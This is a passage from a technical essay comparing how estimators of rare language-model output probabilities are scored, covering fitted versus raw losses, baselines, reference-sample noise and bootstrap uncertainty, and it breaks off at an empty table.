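This stability is reassuring for the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD, but we can learn little from it about zeros, because both methods usually return positive estimates. The losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε grew, and their position relative to the other methods shifted at the largest values. Their ranking therefore depends on the choice of ε, which has no natural value.

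### Fitted and raw scores give opposite rankings

Much of the disagreement between the two language model papers comes from how they treat estimates of zero. The table gives average losses on the 4-layer model.

| Method | Fitted Itakura–Saito loss (Wu and Hilton) | Raw shifted loss, α = 1.5 (Parulekar and Liu) | Raw shifted loss, α = 2 (Parulekar and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
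| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |

Wu and Hilton found that both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and that ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD did much better than both on average at every model size. At α = 1.5, ITGIS beat QLD in only two of the 24 model-distribution pairs (icl on the 1-layer and 2-layer models), and MHIS beat it in none.

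The fit accounts for the direction of the reversal. It replaces every zero from ITGIS and MHIS with a sensible value, and it removes the upward bias that raises QLD's raw loss at α = 1.5. ITGIS and MHIS gain more from the fit because their zeros add much more to the raw loss than QLD's bias does. The asymmetry of the loss cannot explain the reversal, because QLD also leads at α = 2, where the shifted loss is a slightly altered Itakura–Saito loss.

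Several other differences complicate the comparison, the most important being that Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in QLD. To choose its direction for a target, QLD looks for the shortest activation vector that would make the model output that target, subject to a set of inequalities. The program should have ignored tiny violations caused by rounding, but a sign error made it reject vectors that narrowly satisfied the inequalities. Wu and Hilton had thought the tolerance bugs in their QLD code were harmless, but this fix may explain some of QLD's rise in the ranking.

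Parulekar and Liu also reused the sampling temperatures that Wu and Hilton had tuned for ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton chose them to score well after fitting, when an estimate of zero adds little to the error. Someone tuning for raw scores might choose temperatures that produce fewer zeros but noisier estimates. Scoring all the methods' estimates, including the corrected QLD outputs, with and without the fit on the same targets would show how much each difference contributes.

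Zeros may not be the only problem with the raw importance sampling estimates. If the targets were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, an estimator that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 720 at α = 1.5. MHIS averages 1,167 on camel with the 4-layer model, so some of its estimates are probably far too high. But if zeros do produce most of MHIS's overall loss of 380, QLD's lead over it depends on ε, because the penalty for a zero at α = 1.5 is roughly proportional to 1/√ε. Raising ε a hundredfold would then cut MHIS's loss to about 38, below QLD's 47. QLD's loss would barely change because it comes mostly from overestimates.

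The ranking matters for research priorities. QLD grew out of ARC's program of estimating rare behavior from a model's internal activations, without finding an input that triggers it. In his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the cross-validated losses and concluded that "black-box methods are kind of in the lead", meaning importance sampling. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone who calls ARC's agenda "our agenda" replied that the paper reports a negative but inconclusive result for it.

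On raw scores, the same comparison would favor the agenda. Neither reading is wrong, because the two scores measure different things. MHIS outputs appear to contain more information about which targets are rare, but QLD outputs are safer to use without adjustment. A user could also take the MHIS estimate when it is positive and the QLD estimate otherwise.

### Why the fitted ranking survives a change of loss

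A simple model, which appears in neither paper, shows how the fit could have kept Wu and Hilton's average ranking the same under log squared error.

Suppose ln r is normally distributed across targets, with mean β and standard deviation σ. Here β is the systematic bias and σ the scatter that remains. The average losses of the raw estimates are

- log squared error: β² + σ²
- Itakura–Saito loss: e^(σ²/2 − β) + β − 1

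Log squared error is the same for β and −β, but Itakura–Saito loss rises exponentially as β becomes more negative. For example, if σ = 2, estimators with β = 3 and β = −3 both have a log squared error of 13, but their Itakura–Saito losses are 2.4 and 144, respectively.

Suppose the evaluator now multiplies each estimator's outputs by the constant that minimizes each loss. Log squared error is lowest at β = 0, where it equals σ². Itakura–Saito loss is lowest at β = σ²/2, where it equals σ²/2. For both estimators in the example, the fitted log squared error is 4 and the fitted Itakura–Saito loss is 2. Both fitted losses depend only on σ, not on the original bias, so they rank any set of estimators in the same order.

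The agreement may not be perfect, because real errors are not exactly normal and Wu and Hilton's curve has two more constants than this model. The model also leaves out estimates of zero, for which ln r is undefined. The fit gives these estimates a positive value under either loss; otherwise both averages would be infinite.

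## Combining errors across targets of very different rarity

Structural engineers rarely average over problems. Their results tables typically have one row per problem, with the failure probability beside each method's estimate and its CoV, so readers can see whether a method stops working as failures get rarer. This is practical for 20 problems, but the language model testbed has 5,926 targets, so evaluators report each method's average loss instead. That average depends on how rare the chosen targets are and often on a handful of very bad estimates.

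Moustapha and colleagues also split their 20 problems at a reliability index of 3.5, a failure probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, and found that nearly every method did worse on average on the problems with rarer failures. When they split the same problems by the number of random inputs, only some methods did worse on those with more inputs. An average over all 20 problems would not have shown either pattern.

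### The constant baseline

The simplest reference point for an average loss is the constant baseline, the loss from giving every target the same, best-chosen estimate. Let A be the arithmetic mean of the true probabilities and G their geometric mean, so that ln G is the average of ln p. If every target gets the estimate c, the average Itakura–Saito loss is

A/c + ln c − ln G − 1.

Suppose an estimator returns the same constant c for every target. Under Itakura–Saito loss, the best c is the arithmetic mean A of the true probabilities p, and the average loss is then ln(A/G), where G is their geometric mean. Under log squared error, the best c is G, and the average loss is the variance of ln p.

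Both baselines depend only on how the true probabilities are distributed. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the largest is e^Λ times the smallest, the variance of ln p is Λ²/12, and ln(A/G) is approximately Λ/2 − ln Λ when Λ is large.

| Range of true probabilities | Constant baseline, Itakura–Saito loss | Constant baseline, log squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.77 | 1.8 |
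| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.38 | 7.07 |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ | 5.28 | 21.6 |

Wu and Hilton report baselines close to the middle row. Averaged over the eight input distributions, their baselines for the 1-, 2- and 4-layer models are 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 for Itakura–Saito loss, and 6.47, 6.87 and 6.98 for log squared error. These probably differ slightly from the middle row because their targets are somewhat crowded toward the rare end. On the 1-layer model, 23% of the targets have reference probabilities below about 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 17% for an even spread. Such crowding raises ln(A/G) and slightly lowers the variance.

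Losses from test sets with different ranges of target probabilities are not comparable. An Itakura–Saito loss of 3 is worse than a constant prediction would get on targets between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but much better than it would get if the range extended down to 10⁻¹².

The same problem arises within one testbed. On english, QLD removes 36% of the constant baseline's loss on the 2-layer model and 42% on the 4-layer model. Comparing fitted losses alone would make QLD look worse on the larger model, because its loss rises from 1.35 to 1.57, but the baseline loss also rises, from 2.10 to 2.70.

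This percentage, one minus the ratio of the loss to the constant baseline, is easier to compare across settings than the loss itself. Under log squared error, it is the share of the variance in ln p that the fitted estimates explain. For MHIS on the 4-layer model, it is 60% under log squared error and 44% under Itakura–Saito loss.

Wu and Hilton also tested a simple method, Gaussian Logit Difference. It fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to the probability that the target has the highest logit. It reduced the baseline Itakura–Saito loss by only 3% to 5%. On caps with the 2-layer model, it scored slightly worse than a constant (2.68 against 2.63), which can happen under cross-validation when fitted parameters do not carry over to a new target.

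### How one target can control the mean

A thousandfold underestimate has an Itakura–Saito loss of 992. One such error among 256 targets adds 3.9 to the average loss, which is more than the constant baseline's average loss, even if the other 255 estimates are perfect. The same error adds only 0.19 to the average log squared error.

Parulekar and Liu average first over targets and then over the eight input distributions, so one distribution can dominate the final average in the same way. The table uses their raw losses at α = 2, the setting close to Itakura–Saito loss. The medians and shares are calculated from the published loss for each distribution.

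| Model | Method | Mean over distributions | Median over distributions | Share of the mean due to hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | QLD | 7.9 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 1 layer | GA-AMLS | 670 | 438 | 38% |
| 2 layers | QLD | 2,017 | 23 | 91% |
| 2 layers | GA-AMLS | 20,500 | 1,619 | 93% |
| 4 layers | QLD | 857 | 5.0 | 98% |
| 4 layers | GA-AMLS | 4,547 | 70 | 77% |

QLD has the lower loss by both mean and median. Its mean loss is more than 100 times as high on the 4-layer model as on the 1-layer model, while its median loss is slightly lower. Most of the increase in the mean comes from some severe underestimates on hex, so the increase does not show that QLD fails on larger models in general.

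Averaging over distributions also gives targets unequal weight. On the 2-layer model, hex has 159 targets and every other distribution has 256, so each hex target counts 1.6 times as much as any other. At α = 1.5, this produces the near tie between GA-AMLS (50.8) and QLD (53.7). Weighting every target equally gives 39.8 for GA-AMLS and 53.0 for QLD, which puts GA-AMLS clearly ahead. Weighting distributions equally makes sense for predicting performance on a new distribution, and weighting targets equally makes sense for describing this set of targets.

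### Medians and quantiles

A median over targets ignores the size of the worst errors. It also removes the need to choose between absolute log error, log squared error and the loss at α = 1.5. All three increase with |ln r|, so the median target is the same under each, and they rank estimators identically. Estimates of zero need no floor or shift either, provided that they are fewer than half of the estimates.

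The median error can be zero even when an estimator is exact on only 51% of targets and returns zero on the other 49%. An auditor looking for dangerous outputs may care most about the targets in that 49%. Higher quantiles of the error, such as the 90th or 95th percentile, reveal more of these failures.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its results by medians. Its method reduces the variance of sampling estimates by using the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next token, as well as the token it samples. For the expected counts and frequencies of short token sequences, the paper reports a median variance reduction of about 99% relative to crude Monte Carlo with equal compute, taken over the targets with less uncertain results. Applying the method to an importance sampling estimator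 of event probabilities gave a median reduction of 12%.

Half the targets in that second test therefore gained no more than 12%, and the median alone doesn't show whether any got worse. Restricting the first median to less uncertain results is reasonable, because a variance is hard to estimate from a few occurrences. But the restriction probably excludes rare sequences more often than common ones, so the 99% figure may not apply to the rarest sequences.

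Quantiles can also summarize repeated runs on one target. Yang and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the absolute log error, in orders of magnitude, because a limited number of runs may miss the rare, large errors that dominate the mean squared relative error. They compute this percentile for each event and average the results. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, the average was 1.2 for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, so for a typical event, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability.

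This measure gives sensible results in the earlier extreme cases. The unbiased estimator that returns 100p in 1% of runs and zero otherwise has an infinite error. The importance sampler that almost always finds only one of two equal regions has an error of 0.3, or a factor of two, and nearly every run is off by that much.

### Results by band of rarity

Grouping the targets by rarity recovers some of the detail that a table with one row per problem would show. Parulekar and Liu group them by reference count, the number of times each target occurred among the 2³² reference samples. The table gives the average loss at α = 1.5 for each of their bands, with the bands converted to probabilities.

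| Reference probability | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 |

The better method depends on how rare the target is, which the overall averages don't show. QLD's loss rises steadily as targets get rarer. On the 1-layer model, its average loss is equivalent to an 83-fold overestimate in the most common band and a 5,000-fold overestimate in the rarest. GA-AMLS has a fairly constant loss except among the most common targets on the 2-layer model, where it does much worse than QLD. It also does worse than QLD among the most common targets on the 4-layer model, by 31 to 10.

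Part of the contrast comes from the shift that keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. In the rarest band, the shift keeps the loss from every underestimate below about 70, but overestimates have no comparable limit. GA-AMLS's worst underestimates therefore have much smaller losses in this band than among common targets, while the shift barely reduces the losses from QLD's overestimates.

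### A test on random networks, scored by decade

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, scores a different kind of estimator separately for each tenfold range of probability. (Hilton is also an author of this paper, but this Wu is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The paper studies multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, with random weights and layers of 256 units. The event is that the input to a unit in the last hidden layer exceeds 3 when the network receives random Gaussian inputs.

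The cumulant propagation method draws no samples. It starts from the known input distribution and uses the network's weights to approximate the means, covariances and third-order cumulants (which measure skewness) of the activations, layer by layer. It gives the same estimate each time for a given network, so its coefficient of variation (CoV) is zero and all of its error is bias.

Wu and colleagues group the true probabilities into tenfold ranges and score each group by

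√(average of (p̂ − p)²) / √(average of p²).

An estimator that always returns zero has a score of exactly 100%. For crude Monte Carlo with N samples, the score is about the same as the CoV, 1/√(Np), if every probability in the group is close to p. The score exceeds 100% when p is below 1/N. When p is 1/(100N), the score is about 1,000%, ten times worse than always returning zero.

Cumulant propagation uses about as much computation as 5,695 samples, so 1/N is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Its error is below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that. It does better than every baseline, including an estimate of zero, until the probabilities are nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Two of the baselines use samples to estimate the distribution of the unit's input and then extrapolate to the threshold. They also do better than an estimate of zero just below 1/N. At sufficiently low probabilities, no method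 does significantly better than an estimate of zero.

Grouping targets by decade (a factor of ten in probability) makes squared error usable here. If targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over four decades, the most probable decade would account for 99% of the average of p². Within a single decade the imbalance is smaller, but the upper half on the same scale still accounts for 91%.

The measure also has the same weakness as relative error. An estimator that reports a tenth of every true probability scores 90%, barely better than the 100% from always reporting zero, although each estimate is off by only one order of magnitude. A score near 100% in the rarest groups therefore doesn't prove that a method's estimates are useless. A score under 30% is easier to interpret, because it requires small relative errors on the targets that dominate the group.

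### Giving rarer targets extra weight

Instead of reporting groups separately, an evaluator can weight targets by rarity. Without weights, the power-family loss at α = 1.5 counts the same ratio r 100 times as much at p = 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The weight p^(α−2) removes this difference, and Parulekar and Liu generalize it to

p^(α−2−γ),

which leaves a loss of p^(−γ) × f(r). A positive γ is what they call a rarity premium, which makes a target count 10^γ times as much as one that is ten times more probable. They suggest a γ of 0.5 to 1 for stress tests of the rarest events and 1 to 2 for catastrophic-risk audits.

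The table shows the effect on 256 targets whose probabilities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The effective number of targets is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is the number of equally weighted targets that would give an equally stable average if the losses f(r) were independent and had the same variance.

| γ | Weight at 10⁻⁹ relative to 10⁻⁵ | Share of weight on the rarest decade | Effective number of targets |
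|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 256 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 69% | 109 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 90% | 56 |
| 2 | 100 million | 99% | 28 |

With γ = 2, nearly all the weight is on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, which also have the noisiest reference probabilities. An evaluator interested in those targets could report the error on this rarest band by itself, which is easier to understand.

The premium is also hard to justify by rarity alone. At α = 2, the loss can represent the cost of wrong decisions by users whose precautions all cost the same. Setting γ = 1 then amounts to assuming that an event ten times rarer has stakes ten times as high. This may hold for some disasters, but rarity does not make a token more dangerous. If evaluators know which events would do more harm, they can weight those events directly.

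The premium can also counteract a high α. Because its weight depends on p, an uncertain estimator's best report becomes the mean of p^(α−1−γ) divided by the mean of p^(α−2−γ). If 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ are again equally likely and α = 2, the best report is 5 × 10⁻⁶ when γ = 0 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ when γ = 1. A premium meant to protect against rare disasters therefore encourages estimators to report lower probabilities. The two effects cancel when γ = α − 2, because p^(α−2−γ) is then 1 for every p. They cancel in the setting Parulekar and Liu use to illustrate a catastrophic-risk audit, where α = 4 and γ = 2.

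In their results, raising γ from 0 to 1 at α = 2 left QLD ahead of GA-AMLS but narrowed its lead, because QLD's overestimates are largest for the rarest targets.

### Bias, spread and repeated runs

The earlier split of log error into average bias (b), differences between targets and variation between runs also applies to the average squared error, which in orders of magnitude is

b² + (variance between targets) + (variance between runs).

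A constant multiplier can remove the first term, and averaging many runs can shrink the last. Neither affects the variance between targets.

In the repeated-run study by Parulekar and Liu, the last term was at most 1.2% of the total variance, and 0.2% in the median setting. Averaging five runs would therefore remove less than 1% of the variance and take five times as much computation. An evaluator of GA-AMLS or QLD learns more by using the same computation on new targets.

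The study also shows that a small CoV can be very misleading. QLD's typical variation between runs corresponds to a CoV of at most about 9%, which many engineers would take as a sign of precision, but its errors differed between targets by a typical factor of 4 to 63, even after removing its average bias.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale over four orders of magnitude, the log error of the constant baseline has a standard deviation across targets of 4/√12, or 1.15 orders of magnitude. QLD (1.8) and GA-AMLS (3.1) both exceeded this in their worst settings. In those settings, correcting only the average bias would leave a larger log squared error than giving every target the same estimate. The raw outputs may still contain information, but using it would require a correction that also compresses their range, such as Wu and Hilton's fitted curve.

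### How certain is an average?

The average loss over the 2,048 targets on the 1-layer model is less precise than it would be if the targets were independent. QLD uses the same 2¹⁶ samples for every target in an input distribution, and GA-AMLS fits its activation distribution to one shared sample. An unlucky sample or a poor fit can affect all 256 targets in that input distribution at once.

If targets come in groups of m and losses in the same group have correlation ρ, then n targets are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 256 and a correlation of only 0.05, 2,048 targets are equivalent to about 149 independent ones.

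The evaluator should therefore treat the input distribution as the unit of sampling. A bootstrap does this by drawing eight distributions at random with replacement, keeping all the targets in each, and recalculating the average. The middle 95% of several thousand such averages gives an approximate interval. The three language models share a design and training data, so each draw should include the distribution's results on all three.

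Comparisons between methods should use the same targets, because some distributions are hard for every method. The table compares fitted Itakura–Saito losses on the 4-layer model, using the eight distribution averages published by Wu and Hilton. The paired standard error comes from the eight differences between the two methods. The unpaired standard error treats the methods as if they had been tested on separate distributions.

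| Comparison | Difference in average loss | Paired standard error | Unpaired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD minus ITGIS | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| QLD minus MHIS | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ITGIS minus MHIS | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

With eight distributions, a difference needs to be about 2.4 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest difference, between QLD and ITGIS, is the best established, because their losses rise and fall together across distributions. Pairing the losses by distribution doesn't help the comparisons with MHIS, which does well on different distributions from the other two. The gap between ITGIS and MHIS is only 1.6 standard errors, so the evidence that MHIS is better on the largest model is weak.

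Resampling doesn't make an average more informative when one group dominates it. At α = 2, QLD's raw loss on the 4-layer model averages 857 with hex and 15 without it. Bootstrap samples of the eight groups omit hex about a third of the time, since (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34, so the resampled averages range from tens to thousands. Reporting hex separately is more informative than any interval around 857.

Uncertainty is easier to measure with random networks because each new set of random weights gives an independent test. Wu and colleagues used 205 random networks, with probabilities spanning seven orders of magnitude, and calculated error bars from the variation between networks. The eight input distributions for the language models were chosen by hand, so a standard error across them measures variation among similar distributions and may be far too small for ordinary text.

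## Allowing for error in the reference probabilities

The scores so far treat each reference probability as exact. In the language model testbed, however, each reference is a crude Monte Carlo estimate from 2³² samples, p_ref = k/2³², where k is the target's reference count.

The count k is almost exactly Poisson with mean λ = 2³²p. Its standard deviation is √λ, so the relative standard error of the reference is 1/√λ. The last two columns of the table give the approximate loss from this noise alone.

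| True probability p | Expected count λ | Relative standard error | Log squared error from noise | Itakura–Saito loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.0023 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% | 0.00023 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

A target with p = 10⁻⁹ has a 97% chance of occurring between one and nine times, so its reference probability can be a quarter of the true probability or double it.

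### The loss of a perfect estimator

An estimator that returns exactly p for every target still has a positive loss, because the evaluator compares p with p_ref. Let x = p_ref/p, which has mean 1 and variance 1/λ. When x is close to 1, the log squared error (ln x)² is about (x − 1)², so it averages about 1/λ. Itakura–Saito loss is about half as large for small errors, so it averages about 1/(2λ). The same is true for every α in the power family, because all of its losses are close to (r − 1)²/2 near r = 1.

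Nobody knows λ exactly, but k is a good substitute when it is moderately large. The floor is then about 1/k under log squared error and 1/(2k) under Itakura–Saito loss. With only five occurrences, these formulas somewhat underestimate the floor.

The floor, averaged over the targets on the 1-layer model, is roughly 0.04 under log squared error and 0.02 under Itakura–Saito loss. The lowest losses Wu and Hilton report for any method on any pair of model and distribution are 1.02 and 0.55. Reference noise therefore accounts for about 4% of even the lowest losses.

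Parulekar and Liu reach the same conclusion measuring error in orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of log₁₀ p_ref is at most about 0.19 for the targets they tested, while the errors of GA-AMLS and QLD vary between targets by 0.6 to 3.1.

The floor would matter for much better estimators. An estimator within 10% on every target would have a log squared error of about 0.01 or less, which is below the average floor. An evaluator could subtract the average of 1/k from the measured loss, but a small difference between two noisy numbers is hard to estimate well. Reducing the reference error to 10% at p = 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹¹ samples, about 23 times as many as Wu and Hilton used.

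### Losses that keep the ranking right

Noise adds to every estimator's loss, but it does no harm to a comparison if it adds the same amount to each. Itakura–Saito loss has this property. Against a noisy reference, the loss is

p_ref/p̂ + ln p̂ − 1 − ln p_ref.

The estimate p̂ multiplies p_ref only in the first term. If the reference is unbiased, averaging over its noise replaces p_ref with p in that term, and the expected loss is

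(p/p̂ + ln p̂ − 1 − ln p) + (ln p − E[ln p_ref]).

The first bracket is the loss against the true probability p. The second is the noise floor, which doesn't depend on p̂, so the expected difference in loss between two estimators is the same as if the evaluator knew p.

Since ln p_ref cancels in every comparison, the evaluator can drop it, along with the constant, and use

p_ref/p̂ + ln p̂.

This is the single-trial loss from which the Itakura–Saito loss was derived, averaged over 2³² trials. It is defined even when the target never occurs in the reference sample, so a test could include targets with p = 10⁻¹⁰, which have a 65% chance of a zero count. The count for one such target gives little information about its probability, but 1,000 of these targets would occur about 429 times in total, enough to measure their average probability to within about 5%.

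The shorter formula's values are usually negative and have no natural zero, so only differences between estimators are meaningful. The formula also gives a loss of minus infinity when the estimate and the reference count are both zero. Adding the shift ε to both p_ref and p̂ prevents the infinite loss.

The argument works for any Bregman loss, because the part of the loss that depends on the estimate is linear in p. Bregman losses include squared error and every unweighted member of the power family, with or without the shift.

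Economists need the same property because they never observe the true variance of an asset's return on a given day. They score forecasts against a proxy, such as the squared return, which is right on average but very noisy. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, shows that some widely used losses distort such comparisons and derives the necessary and sufficient conditions for a loss to preserve the ranking of forecasts.

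Under log squared error, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is slightly below p. The logarithm falls more when a count is below its mean than it rises when the count is above the mean by the same amount, so the average of ln p_ref is lower than ln p by about 1/(2λ).

At p = 10⁻⁸, this bias is about 1.2%. An estimator that is 2% too high is closer to the truth than one that is 3% too low, but it has a higher expected log squared error against the noisy reference. The effect is minor for large errors. A tenfold overestimate scores only about 2% worse than a tenfold underestimate. So log squared error is still usable in the current testbed, but would be a poor choice for comparing estimators accurate to a few percent.

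Two losses can each preserve their own ranking despite noise in the proxy and still disagree with each other. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, criticize the practice of using only losses that are robust to such noise, and show that two of these losses can rank forecasts in completely contradictory ways. The reversal between α = 1.5 and α = 2 is the same problem, and exact references would not remove it.

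The property also holds only on average. If an estimate is 1,000 times too low, its Itakura–Saito loss is roughly 1,000 times x. At p = 10⁻⁹, noise in the reference gives that loss a standard deviation of about 480. The estimate will still score badly, but its contribution to the average loss could easily be half or one and a half times what it should be.

### Noisy weights and noisy selection

The guarantee fails if the evaluator also uses p_ref to weight the targets. Parulekar and Liu calculate their weights from the reference probabilities, as p^(α−2−γ), where γ is the rarity premium. The weight and the loss then contain the same noise, so averaging no longer simply replaces p_ref with p.

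For small noise, the estimate with the lowest expected weighted loss is p multiplied by about

1 + (α − 2 − γ)/λ.

When α = 2 and γ = 0, every weight is 1 and the best estimate is still p. When α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the best estimate is below p by a fraction 1/(2λ), as it is under log squared error. When α = 1.5 and γ = 2, that fraction is 2.5/λ, or about 6% at p = 10⁻⁸.

A premium causes a larger problem because it gives the most weight to targets whose references came out too low. Suppose two targets both have an expected count of 10, but one occurs 5 times and the other 20 times. With γ = 2, the first gets 16 times as much weight as the second for the same measured ratio, although the two are equally rare.

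Selection causes a similar error. The lower cut-off of 10⁻⁹ applies to the reference probability, so a target had to occur at least five times to qualify. Near this limit, a target was more likely to qualify if its count was high by chance. The values in the table follow from the Poisson distribution.

| True probability p | Chance of at least five occurrences | Average p_ref/p if the target qualifies |
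|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 4.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7% | 2.5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 43% | 1.45 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 93% | 1.05 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 100% | 1.00 |

Some targets in the testbed have true probabilities below 10⁻⁹, and their reference probabilities are much too high. A perfect estimator would appear to underestimate the probabilities of these targets.

If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, including below the cut-off, the average of p_ref/p is about 1.25 for targets with exactly five occurrences but only 1.03 over the whole range. An overall bias of 3% hardly matters compared with errors of a factor of ten or more. The bias matters more for a score with a rarity premium, because such a score concentrates on the rarest targets.

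An evaluator can avoid both problems by splitting the reference sample in two. The first half determines which targets to include and how much weight each gets, and the second half provides the references for scoring. Noise in the second half is independent of the choices made with the first, so the references are unbiased again. However, splitting the sample makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Some targets will also have a zero count in the second half (the chance is 12% for a target with p = 10⁻⁹), so the evaluator needs the form of the loss that allows zero counts.

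### Leaving out the noisiest targets

Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the targets that had fewer than 20 reference occurrences, and then without those that had fewer than 50. The first filter limits the relative standard error of the reference probabilities to about 22% and removes over a fifth of the targets. The second limits it to about 14% and removes about a third.

The table shows how the filters affect the average loss at α = 1.5. The averages are calculated from the published results for each range of counts, and every target has equal weight.

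| Model | Method | All targets | k ≥ 20 | k ≥ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | QLD | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| 1 layer | GA-AMLS | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 layers | QLD | 53 | 38 | 31 |
| 2 layers | GA-AMLS | 40 | 45 | 51 |
| 4 layers | QLD | 47 | 34 | 27 |
| 4 layers | GA-AMLS | 21 | 22 | 23 |

QLD is ahead on the 2-layer model with either filter. On the 4-layer model, GA-AMLS keeps only a narrow lead with the stricter filter. Parulekar and Liu therefore claim only that the advantage of GA-AMLS lies in the rarest events, and gave up any claim that it is uniformly better when the loss treats overestimates and underestimates equally.

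The results by count band support this. In both the 2-layer model and the 4-layer model (shown in the table), GA-AMLS has the lower loss in every band below 2,000 occurrences, and QLD has the lower loss in the most common band.

| Reference count k | Targets | Largest relative standard error | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 417 | 45% | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| 20 to 49 | 240 | 22% | 71.6 | 16.2 |
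| 50 to 199 | 325 | 14% | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 421 | 7% | 33.5 | 20.5 |
| 2,000 or more | 524 | 2% | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Reference noise explains very little of this pattern. In the first row, QLD's average loss is equivalent to a 2,500-fold overestimate and GA-AMLS's to a 125-fold one. A typical reference error of 45% cannot produce a gap of that size. In the last row, the references are accurate to about 2%, so reference error does not explain the poor result for GA-AMLS.

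The filters change the comparison mainly because they change how rare the remaining targets are. QLD overestimates the rarest targets most, so removing them lowers its average even if the reference probabilities for those targets are accurate. An evaluator who wants to reduce noise without changing the mix of targets has to draw more reference samples.

GA-AMLS also stays ahead under both filters when Parulekar and Liu set α = 1.5 and γ = 1 or 2, so its lead in the weighted scores does not come only from targets with very few occurrences. But this result adds little to the count bands, because the premium puts most of the weight on the rarest remaining targets, where GA-AMLS leads anyway.

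### Exact and simulated references in reliability problems

Reference probabilities in structural reliability are often much less noisy, but the methods under test are also much more accurate, so the remaining noise can matter more. The benchmark of Lorek and colleagues includes some exact references and some estimated from crude Monte Carlo runs of 5 × 10⁷ samples.

One of the problems with an exact answer is to find the probability that a scaled sum of 100 independent normal variables exceeds 3.5. The scaled sum is a standard normal variable, so this probability is known to be 2.326 × 10⁻⁴. One of the samplers has a CoV of 0.61% on this problem, which agrees fairly well with its average absolute log error of 0.0070.

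The image classifier problem has only a simulated reference. On this problem, the same sampler's log error is eight times its CoV because its estimates average about 5% below the reference. The reference was simulated with 5 × 10⁷ samples, in which the event should occur about 3,000 times. This gives the reference a relative standard error of 1.8%, more than twice the sampler's CoV.

A log error measured against such a reference can make the worse method look better. A simpler version of the sampler has a CoV of 2.4%, more than three times as high, yet its log error is slightly lower, at 0.050, because its estimates average 5.72 × 10⁻⁵, which happens to be a little closer to the reference.

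Another problem, with 40 random inputs, has a gap in the opposite direction. Its reference is 3.15 × 10⁻⁵, but several samplers, including one with a CoV of 0.9%, average about 3.39 × 10⁻⁵. If both references came from runs of 5 × 10⁷ samples, each gap is about three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The samplers could share a flaw, since they all fit mixtures of Gaussians. If they all missed the same part of the event, they would agree on an estimate that was too low, which could explain the classifier problem. Missing part of the event would not explain the estimates above the reference in the 40-input problem, so an error in the reference is more plausible there.

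A loss that preserves rankings on average would not settle either case, because it relies on errors canceling over many targets, and here there is one target with one reference. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 450 million samples to match a CoV of 0.6% on the classifier problem. An evaluator could instead build the reference from a long run of an importance sampler, but the reference would omit any region that the sampler misses, and methods that miss the same region would score well.

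## A comparison worked through, and what to report

Which estimator looks best can depend on the metric, even when the reference probabilities are exact. This example uses five targets, with true probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, and three invented estimators. A is exact on the three most probable targets and returns zero on the other two. B is always ten times too high. C is always wrong by a factor of 3, alternately too high and too low.

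| True probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
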